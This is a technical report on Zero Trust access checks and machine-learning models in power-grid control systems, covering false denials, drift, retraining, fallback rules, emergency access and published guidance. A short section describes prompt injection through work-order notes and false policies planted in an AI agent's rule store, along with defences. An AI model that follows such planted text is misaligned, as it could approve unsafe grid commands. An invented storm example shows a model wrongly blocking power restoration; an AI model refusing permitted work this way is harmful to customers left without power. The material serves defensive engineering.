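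An attacker can also adjust false data to deceive a learned detector. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) proposes using a pool of neural networks instead of one and making small changes to the electrical properties of the lines. The attacker then has to deceive several models while the grid changes, but the utility has to test and maintain every model.

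### Text that misdirects a language model

A language model receives both its instructions and the notes in a work order as text, so it may follow a sentence in a note as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and CISA's AI guide lists it among the risks specific to AI. A rule engine, by contrast, treats a note as a value to store or compare.

Roy and colleagues, whose Agentic-ZTA uses language models to decide on access, cite a survey that names two further threats. An intruder might plant a false policy in the store where the agents look up rules, or take over the agent that directs the others. Agentic-ZTA's defence is to give agents only verified policies and data. This helps against policies that a model invents, but if an intruder can edit the store, an agent will cite the false policy as its authority.

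They also use a setting that removes random variation from the models' answers. That makes decisions easier to audit, but misleading text that works once will probably work every time.

Engineers can check whether a request's free text misled the model by running the request again without it. If the decision changes but the relevant facts haven't, the text probably influenced it. A safer design gives the model only fixed fields with a list of permitted values, requires a signature for every policy change, and uses written rules that can override the model's approvals. CISA's AI guide goes further and advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

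### How one false denial leads to the next

In ZT-DAC, recent denials lower the trust score, with a weight of 0.30. This helps against an intruder who tries one forbidden action after another, but one mistaken denial can also lead to more. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not publish how they convert denials into a risk value, so we assume that each recent denial lowers the score by 6 points, up to the maximum of 30.

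An engineer is repairing storm damage at night. The hour and the rate of requests lower the score by 12 points, to 88. The first request fails because an outdated record lists the engineer's laptop as unpatched. A colleague corrects the record within a minute.

| Attempt | Earlier denials | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88 | Denied because of the outdated record |
| 2 | 1 | 82 | Denied because of the score |
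| 3 | 2 | 76 | Denied because of the score |
| 4 | 3 | 70 | Denied because of the score |

The original problem is gone by the second attempt, but the engineer still cannot get in, and each retry makes matters worse. The retries would also increase the request rate, which the table does not include.

An outsider might cause the same lockout deliberately. If the system counts failed requests against the name they carry, three failures under the engineer's name lower the engineer's score by 18 points, enough to bring even a perfect 100 below 85. Because ZT-DAC also rescores open sessions, the failures could cut the engineer off in the middle of a repair. The typical sign is a burst of failures from an unfamiliar address shortly before a legitimate user loses access.

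The system should therefore count a denial against a person only after the requester has proved that identity. It can count failed logins against the sending address or device instead. This stops an outsider without credentials, but it does not help the engineer in the example, whose denials are all under a proven identity. Several remedies could:

| Remedy | When the engineer gets in after the first denial | Main weakness |
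|---|---|---|
| Decay: the penalty halves every 10 minutes | After 10 minutes without a retry | Frequent retries cancel the decay |
| Cap: denials cost at most 3 points in total | At the next attempt | An intruder who tries 50 forbidden actions also loses only 3 points |
| Human reset: the control room clears the count | When someone answers and confirms the engineer's identity | Queues during a storm, and impostors who ask for a reset |
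| Decay, with identical retries counted once | After 10 minutes, however often the engineer retries | Different commands still count separately |

Decay alone works badly when people or automatic programs retry quickly. If the engineer retries every five minutes, each new denial adds 6 points before the old penalty has fallen far enough. The penalty before each retry settles at about 14.5 points, which gives a score of 73.5, so the engineer never gets in. A server that repeats a failed order every four seconds would stay at the maximum penalty.

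A cap is the quickest automatic remedy. The system can still alert staff to the full number of denials, so they would notice an intruder's 50 attempts. A human reset is useful for the remaining cases if the control room calls back on a known number and logs the reset. Nobody appears to have measured this loop on a grid or compared the remedies in a test, so a utility should simulate the remedies with its own logs, including automatic retries.

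### Drift: seasons, storms and new equipment

A model can also go wrong without an attacker. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviour becomes more or less common, from concept drift, in which the meaning of the behaviour changes. For example, a storm causes data drift when it brings more night-time logins. A utility causes concept drift when it ends a contractor's right to switch a line, because the contractor's requests look the same as before but the model should now refuse them.

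Concept drift is harder to notice because the inputs may not change. When a contract ends, for example, a model trained on last year's decisions will continue to approve the contractor's requests. To prevent this error, the utility has to update its written rules on the day the contract ends.

Data drift is easier to monitor. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) lists seasonal changes, the environment and factors missing from the model among the causes of drift. It recommends ADWIN, a method that keeps a window of recent data, which grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change. This helps show when a change began but does not identify its cause, which could be a storm, a delivery of new batteries or an intruder.

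A rise in denials for one group, such as staff who have just moved to the night shift, is a useful warning sign on a grid. Utilities plan many of these changes, so they can enter new shift times in the access system in advance and give a new battery fixed limits until it has a history.

Training has to cover all operating modes, including maintenance, storms, emergency load reductions and restarts after a blackout, because a model may block legitimate commands or miss attacks in a mode it wasn't trained on.

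Liu and colleagues tested how switching affects detection by changing which lines were connected in their simulated grids, as utilities do for maintenance. They trained a neural network on raw measurements that included the new kind of false data. Its F1 score was 0.75 on the line arrangement it was trained on and 0 on the others, so it caught essentially no attacks after a switch. Training on up to ten arrangements raised the score on unfamiliar ones only to about 0.5. A real grid can have thousands of arrangements, so collecting more data may not be enough. The engineer may also need to choose inputs less sensitive to switching.

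### Retraining as an engineering change

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on newer data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining at fixed intervals from retraining when a drift detector raises an alarm. On a grid, retraining automatically after an alarm is risky. If an intruder caused the drift, the model would learn to treat the intruder's behaviour as normal. Engineers should therefore find the cause of the drift before they retrain the model.

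Regular retraining can also let an intruder gradually shift what the model accepts. Suppose a model accepts orders up to 10% above the highest recent one and retrains every week. An intruder who always stays just under the limit could more than double that limit in eight weeks, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. A fixed power limit in the written rules stops this, and comparing each new model with one from a year ago can reveal it.

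The choice of training data can also mislead the model. A sliding window uses only recent records, so a model trained on the 90 days to the end of November has no data from January. Training on the full history includes earlier winters but also outdated habits. In five years of records, a shift pattern introduced last month accounts for less than 2% of the data. A utility could combine records from the last few months with those from selected storms, restarts and winters in earlier years, and remove records of equipment no longer in use.

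Retraining the model can change who gets access even when nobody has edited a rule, so it should go through the same formal process that CISA recommends for changes to Zero Trust rules. Reviewers need to see the results of replaying old logs through the old and new models, along with a list of the records that engineers added to or removed from the training data. The utility should also keep the old model ready to restore.

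*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) proposes comparing each retrained intrusion detector with the current one before replacing it. None of the adaptive systems it reviews makes this comparison for each proposed model. CISA notes that formal reviews in OT are almost always slower than office updates and recommends a procedure for urgent cases. During a review, a utility can reduce a drifting model's authority, for example by letting it raise alerts but not block requests.

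### Learned baselines and written specifications

CISA's joint guide describes two ways to detect unusual behaviour in OT. The first is a learned baseline, which is a statistical description of past activity, and the system flags departures from it. A baseline for the factory battery might record that the aggregator normally discharges it between 17:00 and 20:00. The second is a written specification, which defines valid behaviour, much as a simple safety system does. For the same battery, engineers might specify a maximum of 40 kW, no discharge below 10% charge and no orders during maintenance.

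| Event | Learned baseline | Written specification |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder discharges the battery at 40 kW at 4 a.m. | Probably flags it | Allows it |
| An order exceeds 40 kW, as others did during training | Probably allows it | Flags it |
| The grid restarts after its first blackout in 20 years | Probably flags it | Allows it if engineers planned for it |
| The owner installs a larger battery | Flags its orders until retraining | Flags its orders above 40 kW until someone changes the limit |
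| An intruder copies the usual evening orders | Allows them | Allows them |

CISA considers baselines highly effective in OT, where activity changes relatively little, but suggests written rules for rare cases such as a command that disables a component or switches the primary controller. Written rules take more engineering work than baselines, and an engineer can forget a valid condition. Operators can help with both methods by identifying harmless events that would cause false alarms.

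Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how much a specification can add when it comes from physics. Their check uses the mismatch left by the state estimator:

J = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + … + (rₘ/σₘ)²,

where each r is the difference between a measurement and its estimated value, and each σ is the sensor's normal error. On the 14-point grid, J is normally about 41, the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The standard check raises an alarm only above 56.9. The neural network's false data had a J of about 8, because the network had removed much of the random noise that real sensors produce. The data fitted too well.

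The researchers therefore also raised an alarm when J was unusually low. This two-sided check needed no training and had an F1 score of 0.971 both before and after line switching. A small neural network given only J scored slightly higher, at 0.994 on unfamiliar arrangements. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right quantity to check, and learning the exact boundary added little.

The two-sided check flags about 5% of normal data, which would be far too many false alarms if every alarm blocked a command. In a related test with a boundary set from normal data, the F1 score fell to about 0.64 when the sensors' errors were correlated. An attacker who knows about the check might also add realistic noise, and the researchers leave that case for future work.

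The two approaches can work together, but how an engineer combines them matters. In *A Hybrid Intrusion Detection System for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*, Joglekar, Eze and colleagues (2026) combine two learned detectors and treat an event as malicious if either flags it. One monitors network traffic and reached 99.99% accuracy, while the other monitors the charging stations themselves and reached 83.47%. Because either detector can flag an event alone, the combined system raises the false alarms of both, which may be acceptable for alerts but not for blocking commands.

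A specification can block orders that are never valid, while a baseline raises an alert or lowers a limit when an order is valid but unusual. The 4 a.m. discharge would then continue at 10 kW while someone calls the aggregator. If the baseline repeatedly flags harmless orders, engineers can add them to the next round of training. If it flags a harmful order that the specification allows, they can write a new rule, which will still apply after the model changes.

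## Keeping power flowing when the check fails

Every check described so far needs a working decision point. If a gateway loses contact with it because of a broken cable, a crashed server or an attack, the gateway still has to handle the next command. It can block everything, allow everything, or apply a smaller set of rules stored locally.

### Block, allow or fall back

NERC considers it safe for most office systems to block access when they cannot verify a requester. It warns that some critical subsystems on a control network must stay open, because blocking their communication could stop the system and even cause deaths. NERC does not list these subsystems, and whether to block access also depends on the type of request.

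| Request | Block everything | Allow everything | Use local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay's trip signal | A fault continues and may injure people | Any device on the segment can forge a trip | Only listed devices can trip the breaker |
| Operator's breaker command | The control room cannot isolate a fault or restore power | An intruder can switch breakers | Only control-room servers can switch breakers |
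| Vendor's remote session | Maintenance waits | An intruder with the vendor's password gets in | Adds risk for little benefit |
| Public charging session | Drivers may be stranded | Anyone charges for free | Known customers get a limited amount |

Local rules suit the breaker command and the charger. For the breaker, the gateway also needs its own copy of the work tags, which mark lines where crews are working, so that it can refuse to energise those lines. A charging station can store a list of known card numbers and allow up to 20 kWh per card while the station is offline. That is enough to drive about 100 km, and at $0.40 per kWh a fraudulent session would cost the operator up to $8.

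When the gateway cannot reach the decision point, it should block new vendor sessions. It should let a firmware update finish if it has already verified the firmware's signature, because stopping halfway could disable the device. Trip signals do not need a live check, so the outage should not affect them. Changes to the relay's settings can usually wait until the connection returns.

An intruder can trigger the fallback by cutting the connection, so the local rules should never permit a command that the normal rules forbid. Even then, the outage helps the intruder, because the gateway no longer receives new threat flags or notices of withdrawn certificates. It should at least keep blocking everyone who was blocked before the connection failed.

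The gateway can also fail. *Securing the Grid*, a white paper from the vendor Zentera, advertises a gateway with "hardware fail-open capability" to keep operations running. Failing open is reasonable for a line that must never lose communication, but an intruder who can crash the gateway or cut its power may remove the check. A buyer should ask which failures open the gateway and whether it raises an alarm when it opens.

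If the learned model alone fails, the written rules can continue without it. CISA's AI guide, as quoted in Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*, calls for AI systems that "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". A missing answer from a model with a veto should therefore not count as a refusal. Fixed limits on power and on the whole fleet should stay in force, so that crashing the model does not remove every restriction.

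The gateway also has to detect the failure quickly. If it waits two seconds for an answer to an operator's command, it misses the 500 ms limit. It can test the connection every second and switch to local rules if a command gets no answer within 200 ms. A weak mobile link may fail and recover repeatedly, so the gateway should switch back only after several minutes of stable contact.

### Emergency access

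Local rules cannot cover every repair. Emergency access, also called break-glass access, is a prepared way to reach equipment when the normal checks fail or would take too long. CISA's joint guide on Zero Trust describes it as "non-negotiable" and calls for documented procedures, which may include short-lived accounts and strict auditing. The guide leaves the details to the operator.

At a substation, the crew supervisor could use a hardware key from a sealed box on site. The gateway would verify the key itself, without contacting the company's login system. Each substation needs a different key, so that a stolen one opens only one site. To activate the key, the crew supervisor would radio the control room, where the shift supervisor would read out a one-time code from a printed list. Because access requires both the key and the code, neither stealing the key nor breaking into the network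 would be enough.

Access could last four hours, timed by the gateway's own clock, and the control room could extend it with another code. The key should let the crew read measurements and switch breakers, but not change firmware, edit access rules, delete logs or energise a line that has a work tag.

Several people may use the same key, so the control room must write down who has it. The gateway records each command and sends a signed copy to the control centre once the connection returns. On the next working day, a reviewer compares the commands with the repair orders, replaces the seal and the used codes, and finds out why normal access failed. If crews open the box every week, the normal rules are probably too strict.

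The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* says any attempt to use a break-glass account must trigger the security team's highest-level alarm. It also warns against using such accounts for routine remote access. The alarm is useful when attempts are rare, but if 30 crews used break-glass accounts during a storm, an intruder's attempt could be lost among their alarms. The security team therefore needs the control room's list of expected uses so that it can investigate any attempt not on it.

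### Returning to insecure protocols

The Department of War also requires a way to return control equipment to insecure protocols when the mission requires it, under Activity 2.1.2, which covers device certificates. If an expired certificate stops a substation from accepting commands over a secure protocol, operators could temporarily switch it to the ordinary version, but it would then accept commands from anyone who could reach it.

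This gives an attacker a reason to sabotage the certificates and wait for the operators to turn off authentication. The activity requires controls against misuse but does not name any. Several would help:

- A physical switch at the site activates the insecure protocol, so nobody can do it remotely.
- The switch affects one device at a time.
- An encrypted tunnel from the control centre remains in place, and the gateway blocks all other senders.
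- The gateway allows only the few commands that the emergency requires.
- An alarm repeats until someone restores the secure protocol.

Returning automatically to the secure protocol after an hour would be risky. If the certificates were still broken, the substation would lose contact again, perhaps in the middle of a repair.

OCPP, by contrast, does not let a charging station return to a lower security profile. This is sensible for a charger because drivers can usually find another station, but a substation may have no substitute.

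### Running without outside networks

A local fallback works only if everything it needs is also local. CISA advises designers to "build autonomy into each zone", so that critical functions depend as little as possible on external networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to isolating vital systems, lists shared services that can prevent this autonomy, including login systems, certificate services, network name lookup and clocks. A breaker command might travel entirely within a substation and still fail because the gateway checks its certificate with a server at the head office.

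Governments want operators to prepare for long periods of isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure* sets a target of running vital systems without other networks for three months while critical services continue. In the United States, CISA expects operators to run safely for weeks to months, possibly without vendor support, remote monitoring or cloud-hosted tools, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*.

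These targets are a strong argument against putting a cloud-hosted model in the decision path. If every command needs the model's approval, an internet failure stops all commands. If the gateway instead lets commands through when the model doesn't respond, the model gives no protection during the failure. The cloud isn't needed for speed either, since ZT-DAC's model ran fast enough on a compact computer. A utility could still use the cloud to train models and analyse old logs.

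A local model would receive no updates during a long isolation and could drift, so the utility might limit it to raising alerts after a few weeks. Certificates valid for 30 days would expire during a three-month isolation unless a local server could renew them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems fall behind on security patches and that staff must carry data in on removable drives, which may be infected.

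It recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss dependencies. Suppose a control centre gets the time from a substation, which gets it from the office network. If the utility disconnects only the control centre from the office network, the control centre's clocks stay correct. The dependency shows up only when the utility disconnects the substation as well.

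### One storm, two utilities

In this invented example, two utilities have the same equipment, and both use a model that treats requests from unfamiliar devices or at odd hours as suspicious. Utility A lets the model block any request, while Utility B has prepared for storms.

| Time | Event | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | Forecasters warn of severe wind | Changes nothing | Registers visiting crews and their tablets until noon, and limits the model to alerts for reading data and switching breakers |
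| 22:00 | A tree hits a line, and 8,000 customers lose power | The relay trips the breaker without a live check | The relay trips the breaker without a live check |
| 23:00 | A visiting crew requests the relay's fault record | The model refuses, so an operator reads out the record by phone | The rules accept the registered tablet, and the model sends an alert |
| 00:00 | The substation loses its mobile link | The gateway blocks everything | The gateway switches to local rules |
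| 01:00 | The crew has removed the tree | Emergency access fails because it needs the office login system | The crew gets emergency access with the key and a code by radio |
| 01:20 | The line is ready | Customers remain without power | The control room confirms that everyone is clear and removes the work tag, and the crew closes the breaker |
| 03:00 | The link returns | The control room orders the breaker closed, but the model refuses because of the hour | The gateway sends its log to the control centre |
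| 04:30 | | An employee arrives with the key to the breaker's manual controls and restores power | |

Utility A restores power 3 hours and 10 minutes later than Utility B, which adds about 25,000 customer-hours without electricity. The first 100 minutes of the delay occur because Utility A's emergency login depends on the failed link. The model causes the other 90 minutes, because a late hour alone can push a score below ZT-DAC's threshold. Utility A could have avoided those 90 minutes by authorising the shift supervisor to switch the model off.

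The model's mistake at 23:00 did little harm because an operator could read out the fault record, but the same mistake at 03:00 kept 8,000 customers without power. A utility therefore gains most by no longer letting the model block commands that restore power, even if the model still makes mistakes elsewhere.

Preparing for a storm should not mean accepting every unusual request. *ZT4OT Zero Trust for Operational Technology* (2026), a framework proposed by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes an attacker who logs in at 02:17 with a protection engineer's stolen password. The login is far outside the engineer's normal hours, comes from an unfamiliar workstation, and occurs when no maintenance is scheduled, but a storm crew's login could share all three features.

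The most useful clue in EPRI's example is that, after the login, a relay tries to contact an unfamiliar internet address, although nothing in its design requires it to start such a connection. EPRI's framework compares activity with engineering documents as well as past behaviour, so it can detect this even if nobody has seen the attack before. The combined signals then trigger an alert to a security analyst, and an operator must approve any change to the relay's settings.

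Approving each command could itself delay a large restoration. If 20 crews each send six commands an hour and each approval takes a minute, approvals would occupy two operators full time. An operator could instead approve a complete switching plan, and the gateway could check that each command follows it. Changes to relay settings are rarer and could still need individual approval. Utility B's storm settings still allow its model to block those changes, so EPRI's attacker would not be able to make them unchecked.

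EPRI would also stop the model from enforcing decisions if its false-positive rate exceeded 2% over 30 days. This rule can catch a model that is slowly getting worse, but a storm may be over before the 30-day rate changes. A utility therefore also needs a faster trigger, such as three denied restoration commands within an hour.

### Disconnecting after an alarm

Disconnecting a network can stop an intruder, but it can also cut off the people who keep the power on. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends a plan with several steps. Its example for a fictitious transmission company has five:

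1. Block remote workers from the control network.
2. Block remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Disconnect the office network from the control network.
4. Disconnect lower-priority links to other control networks, including those of other companies.
5. Isolate the control network and vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what triggers each step and keep a printed copy of the plan. Blocking remote workers causes little disruption on an ordinary day but may keep out a needed specialist during a storm. Complete isolation can also interrupt communication with the organisation that balances supply and demand, so staff must be ready to coordinate by phone or radio.

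The NCSC describes more selective options. A utility that gives each vendor separate access can block a vendor that has suffered a break-in and keep the others connected. It can also keep links that send measurements out of a site through a data diode, a device that physically prevents traffic in the other direction. The control room can then still monitor the site, but it cannot send commands over that link.

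In Poland, disconnecting one wind farm's router when the scanning began on 18 December might have protected the heat plant. This would have caused little disruption, because the distribution operator would have lost remote control of only that farm, and its turbines could have kept running without the link.

The harm can be much greater when many devices depend on the same connection. Suppose a false alarm cuts off an aggregator while 10,000 batteries are each supplying 40 kW. If all their orders expire five minutes later, the grid loses 400 MW at once. The batteries should therefore reduce their output gradually, starting at different times.

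According to CISA, the right response to an intrusion depends on what the intruder has reached. If the intruder is on a safety network, shutting down operations can limit the damage to lost money instead of injuries. If the only compromised device is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the owner may reasonably keep operating. The shutdown example fits a factory better than a grid, because a blackout can endanger people, such as patients who use medical equipment at home. Before a utility switches off a substation, it has to compare the risk of a blackout with the risk of running while compromised.

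CISA wants the plan to name the people authorised to disconnect systems. EPRI requires two approvals for isolation, one from its software and one from a security analyst. The analyst may recognise an intrusion without knowing that the link supports a hospital's power supply, so it would be better to have the control room's shift supervisor give the other approval instead of the software. EPRI never allows automatic enforcement on safety-critical systems, whatever the model's score.

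Waiting for two people to approve an action also gives an intruder time. Software could take small, reversible steps by itself, such as ending one vendor's session or lowering a battery's power limit. Disconnecting the office network should need both people's approval, unless tests have shown that the control network runs normally without the office network. Isolating a substation should always need approval from the shift supervisor, with a named deputy for nights and storms. CISA recommends reviewing incident plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year.

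Reconnection needs the same preparation. The Department of War requires the infrastructure to prevent reconnection until the incident is cleared, and then requires a controlled recovery with testing. This stops a hurried operator from letting the intruder back in. But even after a false alarm, the link stays down until someone with the authority to clear the incident does so, so a person with that authority has to be on the night rota too.

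## Guidance, rules and deployments published so far

Utilities can find plenty of advice on building access checks and planning for when those checks fail, but few working examples. A short search, mainly of American publications, found no utility that routinely lets a machine-learning model decide who may control grid equipment. The search did not cover charging operators, vendors' customers or utilities in other countries, so such a system may already exist.

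US government bodies wrote most of the advice. NIST developed a practical Zero Trust guide with 24 vendors, according to its *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025). On 1 December 2026, the Department of Energy published recommendations for cloud services, which a consultant reviews in Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026). SERDP-ESTCP, the US military's environmental research and demonstration programmes, has one of the few projects with planned on-site tests. The project concerns microgrids, which are small grids that can run separately from the main one.

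| Document or project | Date | Sector | Status | Learned model in the access decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC white paper | June 2023 | Electricity | Guidance | Not required |
| Charging security service from PNNL | March 2024 | Car charging | Prototype | No |
| Nuclear research by Kim and Lawson-Jenkins | February 2025 | Nuclear plants | Guidance | Covers trust scores in general |
| NIST practice guide | June 2025 | Offices | Guidance, with laboratory systems | Does not cover OT |
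| Department of War list | November 2025 | Military control systems | Mandatory guidance for the department | Optional |
| AI principles from CISA and partners | December 2025 | All OT | Guidance | Covers AI in OT generally |
| Joint Zero Trust guide from CISA and partners | April 2026 | All OT | Guidance | Not required |
| University of Bradford framework | 2026 | Car charging | Simulation | Yes |
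| ZT4OT from EPRI | June 2026 | Electricity | Design | Yes |
| Iowa State University project | 2024 to 2027 | DERs | Laboratory, with outside testing planned | Yes, as a veto |
| Cloud profile reviewed by Ampyx Cyber | December 2026 | Energy | Guidance | Relevant if the model runs in a cloud |
| Microgrid project from SERDP-ESTCP | Due in 2028 | Military microgrids | Field trial planned | Unclear |

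### Guides for offices and for control systems

NIST's practice guide explicitly excludes industrial control systems, OT and the Internet of Things, though it shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with the control-system guides and is easy to mistake for one. Its *Introduction to the Guide* describes 19 example systems, which NIST and its partners built in a laboratory from commercial products to protect conventional office resources such as laptops, servers and phones. A product's inclusion in one of these systems gives a utility evidence that it can work with other products in an office, but not that it can handle commands to a relay.

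The guide is still useful for a utility's office network. Some of it may also help with jump hosts, which are ordinary computers even when they give access to a substation. NIST stresses that Zero Trust is a set of principles and not a technical specification, so compliance is not an objective and advertising a product as "NIST-compliant Zero Trust" has no clear meaning.

NERC's white paper deals directly with electric utilities, but it is advisory. NERC expects most utilities to start with their office networks, then move to control centres and the zone between office and plant. Control centres mostly use ordinary servers, which utilities replace more often than substation equipment. Control centres are also more likely than substations to have a complete spare system that can take over if a new check blocks something important.

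Substations and power plants come later. NERC thinks changes there may be feasible only at new sites or during major upgrades or long scheduled outages, so a full transition will probably take years. Some old sites may never be suitable, and utilities have to account for the remaining risk there. NERC also warns small utilities against taking on more technology than their staff can manage.

This sequence makes sense for avoiding false denials, but it leaves the most exposed sites until last. The attackers in Poland entered through small, unstaffed substations at wind and solar farms, not through a control centre. A utility that follows NERC's sequence should therefore change factory passwords and require a second login factor at its substations straight away.

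The joint guide of 29 April 2026 covers all kinds of operational technology (OT). CISA wrote it with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, and NIST contributed. It is mainly for US government organisations, but any OT owner can use it. The agencies consider it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply office Zero Trust products to all OT.

EPRI points out two gaps in this federal guidance. The agencies recommend comparing activity with a specification of how the system should behave, but do not prescribe how to derive one. They also recommend a phased transition without defining when a utility is ready for the next phase. EPRI designed its ZT4OT framework partly to fill these gaps.

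CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote the AI principles of 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles cover machine learning, language models and AI agents, and owners may also apply them to older statistical methods.

The agencies give examples of AI at each level of a control network. Near the equipment, a small model might detect anomalies or balance loads. At the site level, a model might predict when a machine needs maintenance. Language models typically belong in the business network. None of the examples is a model that approves or refuses individual commands, so a utility that builds one has to adapt advice written for other uses.

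Some of the risks are worse for an access check than for the listed uses. The agencies warn that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. An access check can stop work by itself, whereas a person usually has to act on a maintenance model's alarm before anything stops. The agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. In the storm example, Utility A could restore power only because an employee knew how to use the breaker's manual controls.

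Training the model also creates a risk, because a utility has to collect operational data from many sites. CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use such a collection to plan a more targeted attack. The logs used to train an access model would show who operates each breaker, when, and from which computer. An intruder could use them to imitate a technician, so they need at least as much protection as the model.

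### The Pentagon's 105 activities

Of the guidance documents in the table, only the Department of War's list is mandatory, and only for the department's own systems. A July 2025 directive requires every part of the department to reach at least the target level of Zero Trust, including on OT. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, the department started work on the 28-page list in 2024 and posted it in November 2025. The list contains 84 target-level activities and 21 advanced ones.

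The deadlines appear elsewhere. Resnick (2025), in *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, a presentation by the head of the department's Zero Trust office, gives these dates:

| Systems | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Fiscal year 2027 | Fiscal year 2032 |
| OT | Fiscal year 2030 (notional) | Fiscal year 2033 (notional) |

Owners of military control systems have until 30 September 2030, the end of the US fiscal year, to reach the target level, but Resnick marks both OT dates as notional, meaning they are for planning and may change. Owners do not need a learned model to reach the target level, because the Department of War mentions machine learning only at the advanced level.

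Two sites at the target level may also have completed different activities, because an owner can remove an activity that does not apply, such as receiving live threat reports at a site with no outside connection. The assessor must document and report the reason for each removal. Anyone comparing two sites therefore needs the list of removed activities as well as the final result.

The list also contains a planning error that affects behaviour analytics. The department names the activities that must come before each one, and three of them depend on each other in a circle. Activity 7.2.6, on baselines for users and devices, depends on 7.3.2, which establishes normal behaviour. That activity depends on 7.3.1, which sets requirements for analytics tools, and 7.3.1 depends on 7.2.6. An owner who followed the order strictly could never start any of the three. The practical solution is to draft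 the tool requirements first, using a rough baseline, and revise them once better data are available.

The department limits the list to control systems it owns, up to the point where they connect to someone else's. For example, the list covers the electrical system that supplies a weapon but not the weapon's own controls. Separate guidance will cover weapons and defence critical infrastructure. The list therefore does not appear to bind a civilian utility that supplies a military base, at least for equipment on the utility's side of the connection.

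The list also doesn't prescribe locks, fences or cameras. The Department of War warns that its measures may not stop an intruder who can physically reach the equipment. This matters for unstaffed substations and even more for public chargers, which strangers are meant to approach. In both places, it may be useful to feed a cabinet alarm into the access rules. If someone opens the cabinet without a work order, the gateway can block local changes to settings until the control room has called the site.

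### EPRI's path from monitoring to enforcement

ZT4OT is the most detailed published plan for using a learned model in decisions about grid access. The model compares activity with a map of the system, which engineers derive from wiring diagrams, configuration files and operating procedures. EPRI proposes recurrent neural networks to analyse sequences over time, such as a login followed by a change of settings, and graph neural networks to analyse connections between devices, such as a relay contacting an unfamiliar computer.

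The results go to a policy decision point, which can ask for more proof of identity or have an operator confirm a command, as well as allow or refuse it. EPRI would introduce the system in three phases:

| Phase | What the system does | Main conditions for the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Passive detection | Analyses copied traffic and raises alerts | False-positive rate below 5% on high-confidence alerts for 60 days, and a map of more than 90% of devices |
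| Advice | Recommends an action to a person, who decides | Operators override fewer than 1% of recommendations for extra authentication, and the owner formally accepts the risk |
| Enforcement | Acts alone in low-risk cases and needs approval in others | None |

The plan's slow pace suits a substation. The system takes 90 to 360 days to learn normal behaviour, depending on how complex the site is. If the 60-day test follows 360 days of learning, the system will run for about 14 months before it gives any advice.

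The 5% condition is hard to apply because EPRI does not define the false-positive rate. If the rate is the share of alerts that are false, a utility that is not attacked during the 60 days may be unable to pass, since nearly all its alerts will be false. If the rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system flags, the example utility with 100,000 requests a day could have 5,000 false alerts a day and still pass. A utility would do better to set a maximum number of false alerts a day and test separately with a red team.

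A low override rate can also be misleading. Operators may reject fewer than 1% of the recommendations because the recommendations are good, or because they are busy and approve whatever appears on the screen. A second engineer could review a random sample afterwards to find out which. A utility also needs about 300 independent recommendations with no overrides to be 95% confident that the true override rate is below 1%, and a small substation might take years to produce that many.

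EPRI describes the passive phase as having "zero operational risk". The model poses very little risk because it receives only copied traffic. But installing a network tap can mean briefly disconnecting a cable, and the collected traffic becomes a new target for attackers.

EPRI calls the framework "research-stage" and lists five open questions, including whether software can reliably turn a utility's mix of drawings and configuration files into a usable map, and whether a realistic test can establish the false-alarm rate. EPRI plans tests in its own laboratory and invites its members to join future pilots. The laboratory tests aim for levels 5 to 6 on a nine-level technical readiness scale, where level 9 means proven in actual operation. Its statements about how well the system will detect intruders are therefore predictions, including the claim that the advice phase will exceed most utilities'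 current abilities.

### Other projects and what they have reported

The Iowa State University project is further along because it has a working system with published error rates. Manimaran Govindarasu, a professor there, says the project aims to verify every transaction. A laptop that logged in to the control centre earlier in the day would have to be verified again before its next connection.

No results for ZT-DAC, the project's access check, have appeared from the Central Iowa Power Cooperative's grid. If a shadow trial started there in January, it could cover the rest of the winter and the spring storms, but it would leave little time to let the model block real commands before the grant ends in July 2027. The project is therefore more likely to record what the model would have done on a real grid than to test it blocking commands there.

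The microgrid demonstration will include simulations, laboratory experiments and on-site tests. It uses software from the equipment maker Eaton, running on gateways that divide the devices into small protected groups. The system will issue and renew credentials automatically. An AI-based monitor will analyse network activity and device behaviour and respond to threats automatically.

SERDP-ESTCP do not specify whether these responses can block a legitimate operator's command. They list several things the demonstration should show, including accurate monitoring, lower credential costs, faster incident reports and better resilience during coordinated attacks, but they do not set a maximum rate of false denials. They should include one, because a microgrid that runs separately from the main grid has few other sources of power, and one refused command to start a generator could cause a blackout.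 The expected benefits, such as low cost and easy integration of old equipment, remain unproven until the project publishes results.

The nuclear work consists of research reports. Kim and Lawson-Jenkins wrote the last of three for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a project that ran from January 2021 to February 2025. They focus on small modular and advanced reactors, whose owners may want remote monitoring, wireless equipment or drones that do not fit the current security rules. Other OT owners can also use the findings.

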